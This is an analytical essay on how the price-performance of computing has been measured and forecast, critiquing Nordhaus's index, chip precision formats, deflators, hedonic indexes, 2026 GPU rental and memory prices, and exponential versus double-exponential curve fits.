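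To check for drift over the full period, Nordhaus asked his colleague Ray Fair to time simple arithmetic on a 1.7 GHz Dell. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus put these times into Moravec's formula and reported that the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person. His chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, and he concluded that chaining had caused no obvious drift.

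The published timings do not seem to produce that result. They imply 0.315 nanoseconds per addition and 0.6 per multiplication, for an average of 0.35. With 32-bit words and a guess of 256 megabytes of memory, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹, and a different guess would barely change this. Either one of the printed numbers is wrong or the index is about 2.7 times too high for arithmetic, instead of slightly too low. A 2.7-fold error would still be small compared with an improvement of more than 11 orders of magnitude.

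The test is good evidence that the index has not drifted by a factor of a thousand, but only for arithmetic. A short program that repeats additions and multiplications hardly uses the main memory, and doesn't use the disk or the operating system at all. The Dell's result would have been the same even if computers had improved much more slowly at searching a database, for example. The test also checks only the total growth, so it could miss errors that cancel out, such as the index growing too fast in one decade and too slowly in another.

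### Does the index understate progress?

Nordhaus argues that any bias from changing tasks probably makes his index understate progress. He compares two fixed sets of tasks. If people had only ever wanted to add, the index would look much the same, because computer power and addition speed grew at very similar rates from 1900 to 1978. If they had always wanted today's tasks, the cost would have fallen even faster than the index shows, because early machines could not have done those tasks at any price. The truth should lie between these cases, and neither implies clearly slower progress than the index.

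This is a reasonable argument about the value of computers to their users over a century. A machine that can edit photographs is worth more than one that can only add very quickly, and an index of speed does not measure that difference.

This argument is much weaker when applied to growth rates. A program that needs a megabyte of memory has an effectively infinite cost on ENIAC. Once machines with a megabyte exist, its cost is finite and falls at whatever rate those machines improve. The extra progress is a single jump when the task becomes possible, so a forecaster who spread it over the whole period would be extrapolating a one-time gain.

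Data from the 1990s is also evidence against Nordhaus's argument. WorldBench tests modern consumer software, which did not exist in the early years of the series, and computers improved more slowly on it than on Nordhaus's index. In 2002 he wrote that the conflicting benchmarks "cast doubt" on whether his argument held after 1990. The 2007 article repeats the argument without that reservation.

More recent data show that the pace of progress can differ between kinds of task for decades. SPEC publishes both speed scores, for finishing one task, and rate scores, for how many copies of a task a machine completes in a given time. Computers with many cores do much better on rate. Coyle and Hampton found that from 2000 to 2022 the cost of computing fell by almost three orders of magnitude on rate scores and just over one on speed scores. From 2015 the cost rose about 15% a year on floating-point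 speed scores, while falling about 11% a year on integer rate scores.

No single correction for bias therefore suits every forecast. Many processors can share the work of training a neural network, so rate scores are the better guide to its cost. Speed scores are more relevant to a program whose steps have to run one after another.

### Numerical precision in AI chips

Most of the arithmetic in AI is floating-point, and floating-point performance has not always kept pace with instructions per second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Their figure for FLOP/s per dollar, as listed in a 2022 review by Epoch AI, is 7.7 years. Over half a century, the total gains at these two rates differ by a factor of about 270.

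The meaning of FLOP/s also depends on whether a chip stores each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less accurate, but a chip can move and multiply more of them per second, and neural networks usually tolerate the loss of accuracy. Our World in Data uses 32-bit speed throughout its chart, which keeps the unit constant but leaves out some of the speed gained from the lower precision that modern AI training typically uses.

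Estimates of how much difference this makes conflict. A 2019 study for AI Impacts found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit fused multiply-add, which does a multiplication and an addition in one instruction. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis found doubling times of 2.5 years at 32 bits and 2.3 years at 16 bits, a difference that was not statistically significant. Epoch AI used a much larger sample, with 470 GPUs at 32 bits and 91 at 16 bits, and suspected that the 1.8-year figure came from only nine data points.

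Both studies compare trends within one format, but a series that changes format partway through is a larger danger. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, can do 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its general-purpose circuits. Its circuits for multiplying matrices can do 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, eight times as many. These figures come from the discussion below *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance*.

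Suppose that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, Epoch AI's exact estimate, for the ten years up to this card. The measured growth then depends on how we count:

| Unit at the start and end | Gain over ten years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations at both | 17-fold | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit at the start, 8-bit at the end | 134-fold | 1.4 years |
| Bit-operations at both | 33-fold | 2.0 years |

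Programs that can use 8-bit matrix arithmetic do get the extra speed. But a forecaster who extends the 1.4-year doubling time assumes that chip makers can repeat the switch every decade. Going from 32 bits to 8 made each number a quarter as long, and doing that again would leave only two bits.

The LessWrong post mixes number formats. It includes an added table of five data points, all but one labelled as 8-bit. The speed listed for the RTX 4090 is its 32-bit figure, and the AMD card's is almost the same as the speed the post had earlier called single-precision (32-bit). For Nvidia's H100, the table lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while a commenter put its general-purpose 32-bit speed at 51 or 67 trillion. Using the higher of those two, the choice of format changes the H100's position on the chart by a factor of 59.

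The last row of the table above uses bit-operations, the unit of Epoch AI's 2026 series, which weights each operation by its length in bits. The RTX 4090 does eight times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, but each counts for a quarter as much, so its 8-bit performance is only twice its 32-bit performance in this unit. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective.

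Counting bit-operations is a sensible way to avoid treating a switch to shorter numbers as pure progress, but it assumes that an 8-bit operation is worth exactly half a 16-bit one. If a company can train an equally good model with 8-bit numbers, a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones is twice as useful in 8-bit, though its bit-operations per second are the same in both formats. If a chip reaches its peak only in a format too coarse for training, the count includes speed that a training run can't use.

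Epoch AI takes its speeds from specification sheets, whereas SPEC times real programs. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. The specified peak can also vary with how the manufacturer defines it. For example, the RTX 4090's 8-bit peak doubles to 1,321 trillion operations per second if we count operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. The same commenter suspected that the H100's figure in the LessWrong table already included such a doubling.

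Using peak speed instead of achieved speed does not distort the growth rate if the ratio between them stays constant. If chips always reached 40% of their peak, the series would be too high, but its growth rate would be correct. But if that share fell from 50% to 35% over ten years, the peak figures would overstate the total improvement by a factor of 1.4 and the logarithmic growth rate by 3.6 percentage points a year.

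## Prices, deflators and the cost of a computation

The charts by Moravec and Kurzweil divide a machine's speed by its purchase price. Human clerks have no purchase price, so a series that starts with hand calculation must instead divide the hourly cost of each method by the number of computations it performs in an hour.

For a person, the main hourly cost is a wage. For a machine, Nordhaus used the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of owning something. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, because the owner could have invested the money elsewhere, and depreciation of 10% a year. Owning a machine therefore costs a fifth of its price each year. He spread that over 2,000 hours of use, about 40 hours a week, and added an estimate of operating costs:

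cost per hour = price × (interest + depreciation) / hours of use per year + operating cost per hour

An $809 Dell that he uses as an example comes to about 8 cents an hour before operating costs. An AI chip makes a better test of the assumptions, because data centres run their chips day and night. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 at $26,000, which gives these capital costs:

| Assumptions | Cost per year | Hours per year | Cost per hour |
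|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's | $5,200 | 2,000 | $2.60 |
| The same, but running all year | $5,200 | 8,760 | $0.59 |
| Running all year, with a further 40% yearly loss of value | $15,600 | 8,760 | $1.78 |

At a peak of 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, the chip does 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A dollar then buys about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations on Nordhaus's assumptions and 4 × 10¹⁷ if the chip runs for data-centre hours. A series that assumed office hours for desktop computers and continuous running for AI chips would show a 4.4-fold gain unrelated to better chips. That equals about 3.6 years of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of the current growth rate.

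Operating costs shrink the difference, since the owner pays for electricity every hour the chip runs. If they came to 20 cents an hour, the first two costs in the table would be $2.80 and $0.79, and the gain would be 3.5-fold.

The last row of the table adds the textbook formula's term for the value that working chips lose as new ones offer more computing per dollar each year. Nordhaus's 10% depreciation seems too low to cover this loss. Epoch AI's growth rate implies a loss of about 40% a year on a logarithmic scale, and including it triples the cost of ownership.

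The allowance for falling prices matters little while progress is steady, because it raises every machine's cost by the same proportion. But it changes when the rate of progress changes. Prices barely fell before 1945, so a yearly cost of 20% of the purchase price is about right for mechanical calculators. Prices fell by 45% a year in the following decade, which would raise the yearly cost of a computer to about 65% of its price. On that basis, early electronic computing was roughly three times as expensive as Nordhaus's series shows. A factor of three is small compared with the total gain of 7 trillion, but it is as large as the worst disagreements over the speed of early machines.

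### General prices or wages

In Nordhaus's figures, a million units of hand calculation in 1850 took 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars, which implies a rate of $1.65 an hour. The dollar figure depends on his choice of deflator. He finds a 73 trillion-fold gain measured against wages, about ten times the 7.1 trillion-fold gain measured against general prices, because an hour of work in 2006 bought about ten times as much as in 1850.

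(The article's conclusion gives a gain of 2 trillion "in constant dollars". That looks like a slip, since 2 trillion is the figure in his results table for computing power alone, with no prices involved.)

Adjusting by general prices measures how much computing someone can buy by giving up a fixed basket of other goods. Forecasters need this version to estimate when a laboratory with a given budget could afford a training run of a certain size. Adjusting by wages measures how many hours someone must work to buy a computation, which is more useful for predicting when using a machine will be cheaper than hiring a person. Moravec's threshold of a $1,000 machine mixes the two. He set it in dollars, but whether a robot makes economic sense at that price depends on the wages of the people it would replace.

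Nordhaus saw two advantages in deflating the price of computing by wages. The result is the relative price of two inputs, computing and labor, that businesses can substitute for each other. Using wages also avoids the circularity of deflating by a general price index, which includes the price of computers. That circularity is probably minor. If computers made up 1% of the index and their price fell by 50% a year, they would lower the index by only about half a percentage point a year.

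The choice of deflator doesn't matter much for most AI forecasts. Over the whole period, wages rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than prices. Over 20 years that compounds to a factor of 1.35, or about nine months of progress at Epoch AI's current rate. Ignoring inflation also has only a modest effect on recent figures. Epoch AI's growth rate is 49% a year after adjusting for consumer prices and 45% without the adjustment, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 1.9 years.

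### How a hedonic index works

Measuring how much the price of a computer has changed is harder for government statisticians than adjusting for inflation, because this year's computer is a different product from last year's. A hedonic price index corrects for this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. An early hedonic study by the economist Gregory Chow covered 1955 to 1965 and used multiplication time, memory size and memory access time as the features.

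The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the prices and features of many models sold over several years.
2. Fit a regression that explains the logarithm of the price by the features and the year of sale. The coefficient on each feature estimates how much more buyers pay for more of it.
3. Use the coefficients on the years to find how the price of a computer with unchanged features moved.

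Suppose a new $1,000 computer has twice the speed and twice the memory of last year's $1,000 model. In the regression, doubling the speed adds 30% to a computer's price and doubling the memory adds 20%. At last year's prices, the new model would have cost $1,000 × 1.3 × 1.2 = $1,560, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 36%. But if the new model finishes every program in half the time, the cost of running a program has fallen by 50%.

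Both figures are correct. The hedonic index values speed at what buyers will pay for it, and buyers rarely pay twice as much for twice the speed. A forecaster who needs a certain number of operations wants the second figure.

Nordhaus also objected to how agencies apply the method. According to Coyle and Hampton, he rejected hedonic regression because it uses a fixed list of features and assumes a linear relationship with price, while the features that matter keep changing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics designed a regression for desktop computers in 1999 that included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers, but no benchmark of how fast the computer ran programs. The bureau dropped it after 2003, and the replacement had no performance measure.

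### The gap between Nordhaus and the official statistics

The official price index for computers fell much more slowly than Nordhaus's index of the cost of computing. In his table, the official index, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, fell 18.7% a year from 1969 to 2004, adjusted for general inflation. His text gives 23% for the same index and period. His own index fell 50.7% a year from 1969 to 2005.

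We have to know which of these figures are logarithmic before we compare them. Nordhaus's 50.7% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 40% a year. Reading it as an ordinary fall would overstate the improvement over 35 years by a factor of about 1,100.

The official figure is less clear. Nordhaus describes the 23% as logarithmic, but a price that falls by an ordinary 18.7% a year lets a dollar buy 23% more each year. So the two numbers may be the same estimate seen from opposite sides, in which case the logarithmic rate would be 20.7%. The gap is enormous on any reading:

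| Reading of the official figure | Official fall in price over 35 years | Nordhaus's fall over 35 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7%, logarithmic | 700-fold | 51 million-fold | 73,000 |
| 18.7%, ordinary | 1,400-fold | 51 million-fold | 36,000 |
| 23%, logarithmic | 3,100-fold | 51 million-fold | 16,000 |

Even the smallest ratio is more than four orders of magnitude.

Nordhaus gives two reasons. First, the official indexes rely on the prices of components and features, so they are accurate only if those prices reflect what each part adds to the computer's usefulness. Second, and more important in his view, computers do much more than compute. The processor in the $809 Dell cost $218. The other $591 went to the disk, ports, software, case and assembly, and he thought their prices were unlikely to be falling as fast.

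This is also a fair reply to anyone who treats his index as the true price of a computer. The index counts the whole purchase price but only the computation it buys, leaving out everything else the buyer gets. He calculated that if computation had fallen from 100% of a computer's cost in 1965 to 25% in 2005, counting only the cost of computation would raise the yearly price decline from 45% to 48%.

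That correction makes his index fall faster, which moves it further from the official figures. If computation made up about 60% of spending on average and everything else kept the same price after inflation, an index of the whole computer would have fallen by about 30% a year. The other parts would then have slowed the official index enough to explain roughly two thirds of the gap. This is a generous estimate, because disks and other parts also got much cheaper.

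The choice of method cannot fully explain why Nordhaus finds a faster price decline either. For desktop computers in the 1990s, one academic study found a hedonic decline of 38.3% a year, and a study that Nordhaus classes as performance-based found 37.2%. Nordhaus's figure for 1990 to 2002 is 57.5%. Some of the remaining difference may come from his index rising too fast, as the comparison with WorldBench suggested.

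The official index is still useful for its purpose of measuring real investment and output, but it is a bad guide to the cost of a FLOP. The quality of such indexes also varies a lot. Coyle and Hampton cite an estimate by the economist David Byrne that about 80% of US production of electronic equipment is measured with price indexes whose quality adjustments are based on little or no research.

### Chips and cloud services since 2000

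Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, but priced processors instead of whole computers. They took release prices from hardware websites, averaged them when the sites disagreed, and adjusted for inflation with the GDP deflator. Some of these prices appear to come from Amazon and eBay listings, and volunteers entered others by hand. For machines with several processors, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips, which probably overstates the cost.

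Their rates are logarithmic too, but in base 10. The paper's 19.5% a year for 2000 to 2005 is therefore 45% in the natural logarithms that Nordhaus uses, the same as his post-war average. Converted this way, their yearly declines in cost are:

| Period | Ordinary processors, average of four measures | GPUs | Official semiconductor price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 45% | – | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 21% | 33% (from 2006) | 5% |
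| 2015–2022 | 3% | 19% | 3% |

After 2015 the official index and the average for ordinary processors agree mostly by coincidence. Cost rose when measured by floating-point speed scores, which cancelled out much of the decline on the other three measures. Without those scores, the average decline was 9% a year.

Coyle and Hampton's GPU figures use the same 470 chips as Epoch AI's estimate of a 2.5-year doubling time. Epoch AI fitted a single line to the data, but Coyle and Hampton allowed the growth rate to change in 2015. Their rates imply a doubling time of 2.1 years before 2015 and 3.7 years afterwards, with a range of about 2.7 to 6 years for the later period.

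They also tracked the hourly prices UK customers paid Amazon for two popular kinds of cloud server, adjusted for inflation and hardware performance. An hourly price is useful because it covers interest, depreciation, idle time and electricity, but it also includes a profit margin. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. A forecaster who saw only the prices could easily have mistaken the effect of competition for faster technical progress.

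### List prices, rents and production costs

The same problem affects the newest series. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because Google and Amazon used to keep the chips for their own data centres. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that advantage is Nvidia's profit margin, which the Google figure leaves out. If spending moved towards Google's chips, the series would show faster progress even if nobody designed a better chip.

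Rents can also move in the opposite direction from purchase prices. In Epoch AI's data, the purchase price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers were renewing contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

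SemiAnalysis attributes high chip rental prices to a surge in demand for AI services and a shortage of memory. Contract prices for two common types of memory chip were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than the added memory cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data-centre equipment, which left fewer chips to rent. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells data on them, so it has an interest in an active market, but later figures from other sources also show high rental prices.

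H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 on one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are a poor substitute for transaction prices because providers often leave them unchanged for months and run out of chips instead of raising them. Measured from SemiAnalysis's earlier figure of $1.70, rents would appear to double in a year using the advertised price but rise 61% using the transaction price, and even the 61% combines two different indexes.

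Rents for newer chips also rose. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B200 without a long contract rose 28% between May and November 2026, more than for the older H100 and A100.

Memory has become a large part of the total cost. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimated that the two main kinds, DRAM and NAND flash, would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast that total capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. That seems extreme, but it shows how much a series can miss if it prices only the processor. Epoch AI's series covers the accelerator card or module without the rest of the server, and it ends in December 2025, before the worst of the memory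 shortage.

### A temporary shortage or a new trend

The rise in rents is large compared with a year of normal progress. If the H100's rent had followed Epoch AI's trend, it would have fallen from $1.70 to about $1.44 by March 2026. The actual price of $2.35 was 63% higher, a gap equal to about 15 months of decline at the trend rate.

Whether they will catch up depends on why prices rose. A shortage raises chip prices without making better chips harder to design, and prices should fall again once supply grows. The B200 contracts suggest that renters and providers expect part of the rise to be temporary. Over the same six months, short-term rents rose by 28%, 12-month contracts by 22% and 24-month contracts by only 14%. If a two-year contract is roughly an average of the rents expected in each year, the expected rent for the second year rose by only about 6%.

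There are also signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said some start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers. This need not contradict the six-month rise, since a fall in the last few weeks could still leave a net increase over the whole period.

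Memory looks likely to stay expensive. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth had slowed sharply, but that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters.

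TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to slow during 2027 but does not expect prices to fall. Its forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), go from rises of 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, the quarterly forecasts imply a further rise of 8–31% over the year.

The cost of using AI has not followed the cost of hardware. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) found that GPU rents and the price of AI tokens, the small pieces of text companies charge for when people use their models, moved in opposite directions during 2026. Rents were rising, so tokens must have become cheaper. More efficient software, smaller models or tougher competition could each explain this, and none would appear in a price-performance series for chips.

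The 2026 rise in prices is probably temporary, though it may take a few years to reverse, and there is no good evidence yet of a lasting change in the growth rate of computing per dollar. One year of data can't settle this, and the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster. At Epoch AI's rate, computing takes about 11.5 years to become 100 times cheaper. A 15-month setback that was never made up would extend that to just under 13 years, while halving the growth rate would extend it to 23.

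## Choosing a curve and a period to fit

A forecaster with a finished price series still has to decide which years to fit and what shape of curve to draw through them. Nordhaus fitted a chain of straight lines to the logarithm of the price of computing, using 235 observations. He let the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that:

| Period | Yearly fall in the price of computing (logarithmic) |
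|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% |

His average for 1850 to 2006, 19.1% a year, fits none of these periods. A forecaster in 2006 who extended that average for 20 years would have expected computing to become 46 times cheaper. One who extended the 1995–2006 rate would have expected it to become about 190,000 times cheaper.

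The average rate depends mostly on how many flat years the series includes. Using the rates in the table, the average is about 19% a year for a series that starts in 1850, 27% for one starting in 1900 and 47% for one starting in 1945.

Only the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear changes in slope. The slowdown after 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its timing is uncertain because the ten-year periods follow the calendar rather than the data. When Nordhaus compared typical machines from each decade, he found a milder slowdown that started earlier. He could not establish when the slowdown began or what caused it.

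### The break in 1944

Nordhaus dated the first acceleration with a Chow test, which fits one line before a candidate year and another after it, then checks whether the two lines fit much better than a single line. The best candidate was 1944, but the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

His measure of performance and his sources also changed around 1944, and a bad splice could have moved the best-fitting break by a few years, so the exact year isn't reliable. But the break itself is real, because a bad splice can't explain why prices then kept falling by around 40% a year for two decades.

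In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, Gray (1999) put the first break later. He saw three growth curves in data from Moravec and two other computer scientists. Price-performance doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. He named the three eras after their technology: before transistors, discrete electronics, and chips with very large numbers of transistors. The first two eras overlap from 1955 to 1960, when price-performance would have had to grow at two rates at once.

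Gray's seven-year doubling time is consistent with Nordhaus's finding of almost no progress before 1945. Averaged over 1890 to 1960, Nordhaus's rates also give a doubling time of seven years, because the average combines 55 years of near stagnation with 15 years in which price-performance doubled about every 1.6 years. For Gray's other two periods, Nordhaus's rates give doubling times of 2.1 years and one year.

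The first break in the same history can therefore fall in 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes were new, or in the late 1950s, when transistors were new. Gray's version makes the transistor look responsible for the acceleration, but in Nordhaus's figures growth was slightly slower after transistors arrived.

### Four curves through the same records

Nagy and colleagues compared possible curves more formally. Their six measures from Koh and Magee cover storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without cost, and they kept only the record-setting points. For a measure y in year t, the four curves are:

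- **Exponential:** ln y = α + βt
- **Two-part exponential:** ln y = α + βt until a break year τ, then α + βt + γ(t − τ)
- **Double exponential:** ln y = ζ + e^(η + θt)
- **Power function:** ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

On a logarithmic chart, the two-part exponential is two straight segments that meet at a bend. In the double exponential, which Kurzweil had proposed, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

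The power function becomes the ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. With λ = −0.1, for example, it shrinks by 0.069 years each year, so a technology that now doubles every two years would reach infinite performance in 29 years. Infinite performance is impossible, so any trend on this curve must break down before then. Nagy and colleagues estimated when each measure would become infinite but found the uncertainties too large for the dates to be meaningful.

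They also allowed for errors that persist. When a record is well above the trend, its neighbours tend to be above the trend too, so ten such points contain less information than ten independent ones. Ignoring this makes the fitted slope look more certain than it is.

Extra parameters generally help a curve fit past data, whether or not they help it predict. To correct for this, the researchers scored each curve with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

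BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower score is better. The exponential has four parameters, two of which describe the errors. The double exponential and the power function have five, and the two-part exponential has six.

With 30 data points, each extra parameter adds 3.4 to the score, and lower scores are better. The two-part exponential has two more parameters than the exponential, so it scores better only if it makes the data more than 30 times as probable as the exponential does.

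The simple exponential failed for all six measures. Among the others, the two-part exponential scored better than the power function on five measures, and the power function scored better than the double exponential on four, but the differences were too small to rank them. The curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards, so the data provide the least guidance for the years a forecaster cares about.

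Nagy and colleagues expected the two-part exponential to predict poorly even though it scored well, because a growth rate that has changed once can change again. They also offered a possible mechanism for the power function. If an innovation needs many components and arrives only when the last one is ready, the statistics of these arrival times can produce a power function, with the exponential as a borderline case. But the derivation assumes that a technology's cost depends on time only through the probability that the innovation has arrived. Without evidence for that assumption, the mechanism is a reason to take accelerating growth seriously but not to expect it.

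### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

Tuomi's 2002 article *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* argued that not even transistor counts had grown at a regular exponential rate. The count on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

Comparing only the first and last points of Intel's transistor counts hides a departure from the trend in between. Intel's 1971 processor had 2,250 transistors, and doubling every two years from there gives 52 million by 2000, fairly close to the Pentium 4's 42 million. But in 1997 the Pentium II had only about 40% of the number this rule predicts. The count caught up largely because Intel started putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same chip as the processor. In 1998 this raised the Celeron's count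 from 7.5 million to 19 million in a couple of months.

Tuomi also pointed out that most charts omit the method used to date each chip. An author could date the 16-kilobit memory chip to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, based on the number shipped. With seven years of leeway for each point, an author can make many uneven histories look like a straight line.

Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars. The other ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost him $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, these machines "never really existed". Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used the word very loosely.

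Tuomi had asked whether the rate of progress was constant. Kurzweil's two machines can't settle that question, because they show only that progress had been enormous, which Tuomi had not denied.

### Do new technologies renew the trend?

Kurzweil and Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has extended Kurzweil's chart, argue that the long trend can be trusted even when recent progress is slow. In their view, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near its limits. By then another technology is ready to replace it, so computing as a whole keeps improving. Kurzweil adds that better computers help engineers design the next ones, and that success attracts more investment, so he expects the growth rate itself to rise.

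If this is right, a forecaster who fits a curve to only the last 10 or 15 years may be measuring one technology as it levels off. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* dismisses doubling times of two to three years because they describe only the "GPU paradigm".

Muehlhauser and Rieber describe one good example of renewal, in which processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, but chip makers then put several cores on each chip and transistor counts kept growing. But a century contains few transitions to judge the next one by, and authors disagree on how many there were. Kurzweil's chart has four, running from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Nordhaus lists seven stages, and so six transitions, while Gray's three curves have only two.

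Suppose every transition so far was an independent success. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, still puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2) after n successes. That is 25% after two transitions, 17% after four and 12.5% after six.

The transitions weren't really independent. Relays are themselves electromechanical devices, and the first vacuum-tube machines in Nordhaus's data appeared only three years after the first relay machines. Integrated circuits are made of transistors. The LessWrong post treats GPUs as a new technology, but they are integrated circuits, which are already on Kurzweil's list. If any new chip design can count, a defender can always call a slowdown the end of one S-curve and a recovery the start of another. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's own warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from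 the selection of segments".

A fairer test is to take the dates of new technologies from Nordhaus's list and see what happened to growth in his regression:

| New technology | First year in his data | What happened to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical machines | 1902 | Prices barely fell until 1945 |
| Relays and vacuum tubes | 1939 and 1942 | Rose from 0.6% to 45% a year |
| Transistors | 1956 | Fell slightly, from 45% to 42.5% |
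| Microprocessors | 1971 | Fell from 36% to 22%, then rose to 74% from 1985 |

Only one of these arrivals was soon followed by a clear acceleration in growth. The other clear acceleration, in 1985, came 14 years after the first microprocessor. It is plausible that microprocessors needed time to mature, and that growth would have slowed more after 1956 without transistors. But if growth can speed up, slow down or stay the same after a new technology arrives, expecting such an arrival does not tell a forecaster which growth rate to use.

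This argument is also subject to a selection effect, because people make it about computing, where progress continued. Muehlhauser and Rieber found less encouraging trends in memory and storage. The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011, and prices were still fairly flat in 2014. Jurvetson argues that wars and depressions had no meaningful effect on the long computing trend, but the floods interrupted the closely related storage trend for years.

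### A double exponential forecast for 2030

In 2023, *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* forecast that price-performance would improve about 10-fold by 2030 if growth was exponential and closer to 1,000-fold if it was double exponential.

The author fitted the double exponential by eye to the band on Kurzweil's chart, not to the machines themselves. The curve's doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years. At that rate, performance would improve about 180-fold in seven years. A 1,000-fold improvement would require an average doubling time of 0.70 years, so the doubling time would have to fall to a little over half a year by 2030. When a commenter questioned the 1,000-fold figure, the author said that it was rough but that they would not guess lower than 100-fold.

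Epoch AI's data now cover more than a third of the forecast period:

| Forecast or measurement | Gain from early 2023 to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10-fold in seven years | 2.5-fold |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 7.8-fold |
| 1,000-fold in seven years, spread evenly | 15-fold |
| Epoch AI's measurement | 2.5-fold |

The exact match with the exponential is partly luck. If we start from the last quarter of 2023 instead, Epoch AI's figures show a 2.6-fold gain in two years. The exponential predicts a 1.9-fold gain, and doubling every 0.93 years gives one of 4.4-fold. The exponential is still closer, but not by nearly as much.

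For the 1,000-fold forecast to come true by the end of 2030, price-performance would have to improve another 400-fold in five years, doubling every seven months. If it keeps growing at Epoch AI's 49% a year, the total gain since early 2023 will be about 18-fold by then.

The post followed the best hardware available, while Epoch AI averages over everything buyers bought, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to the post. But a rough comparison of the best chips is even less favourable to it. At its launch price of $1,600, the RTX 4090 of 2022 offered about 3.3 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, offers 3.6 trillion. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have produced a roughly ninefold gain in three years. Epoch AI does not cover gaming cards, so a newer one may have done better than the TPU.

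The post also claims that anyone making exponential forecasts a decade ahead over the last century would have been "consistently wrong", always expecting too little progress. In Nordhaus's data, a forecaster who extended the previous period's growth rate would have expected too little progress in 1945 and 1985, and too much in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995. The errors in 1945 and 1985 were by far the largest, so allowing for sudden acceleration is reasonable. But a doubling time that keeps getting shorter would not have produced four slowdowns.

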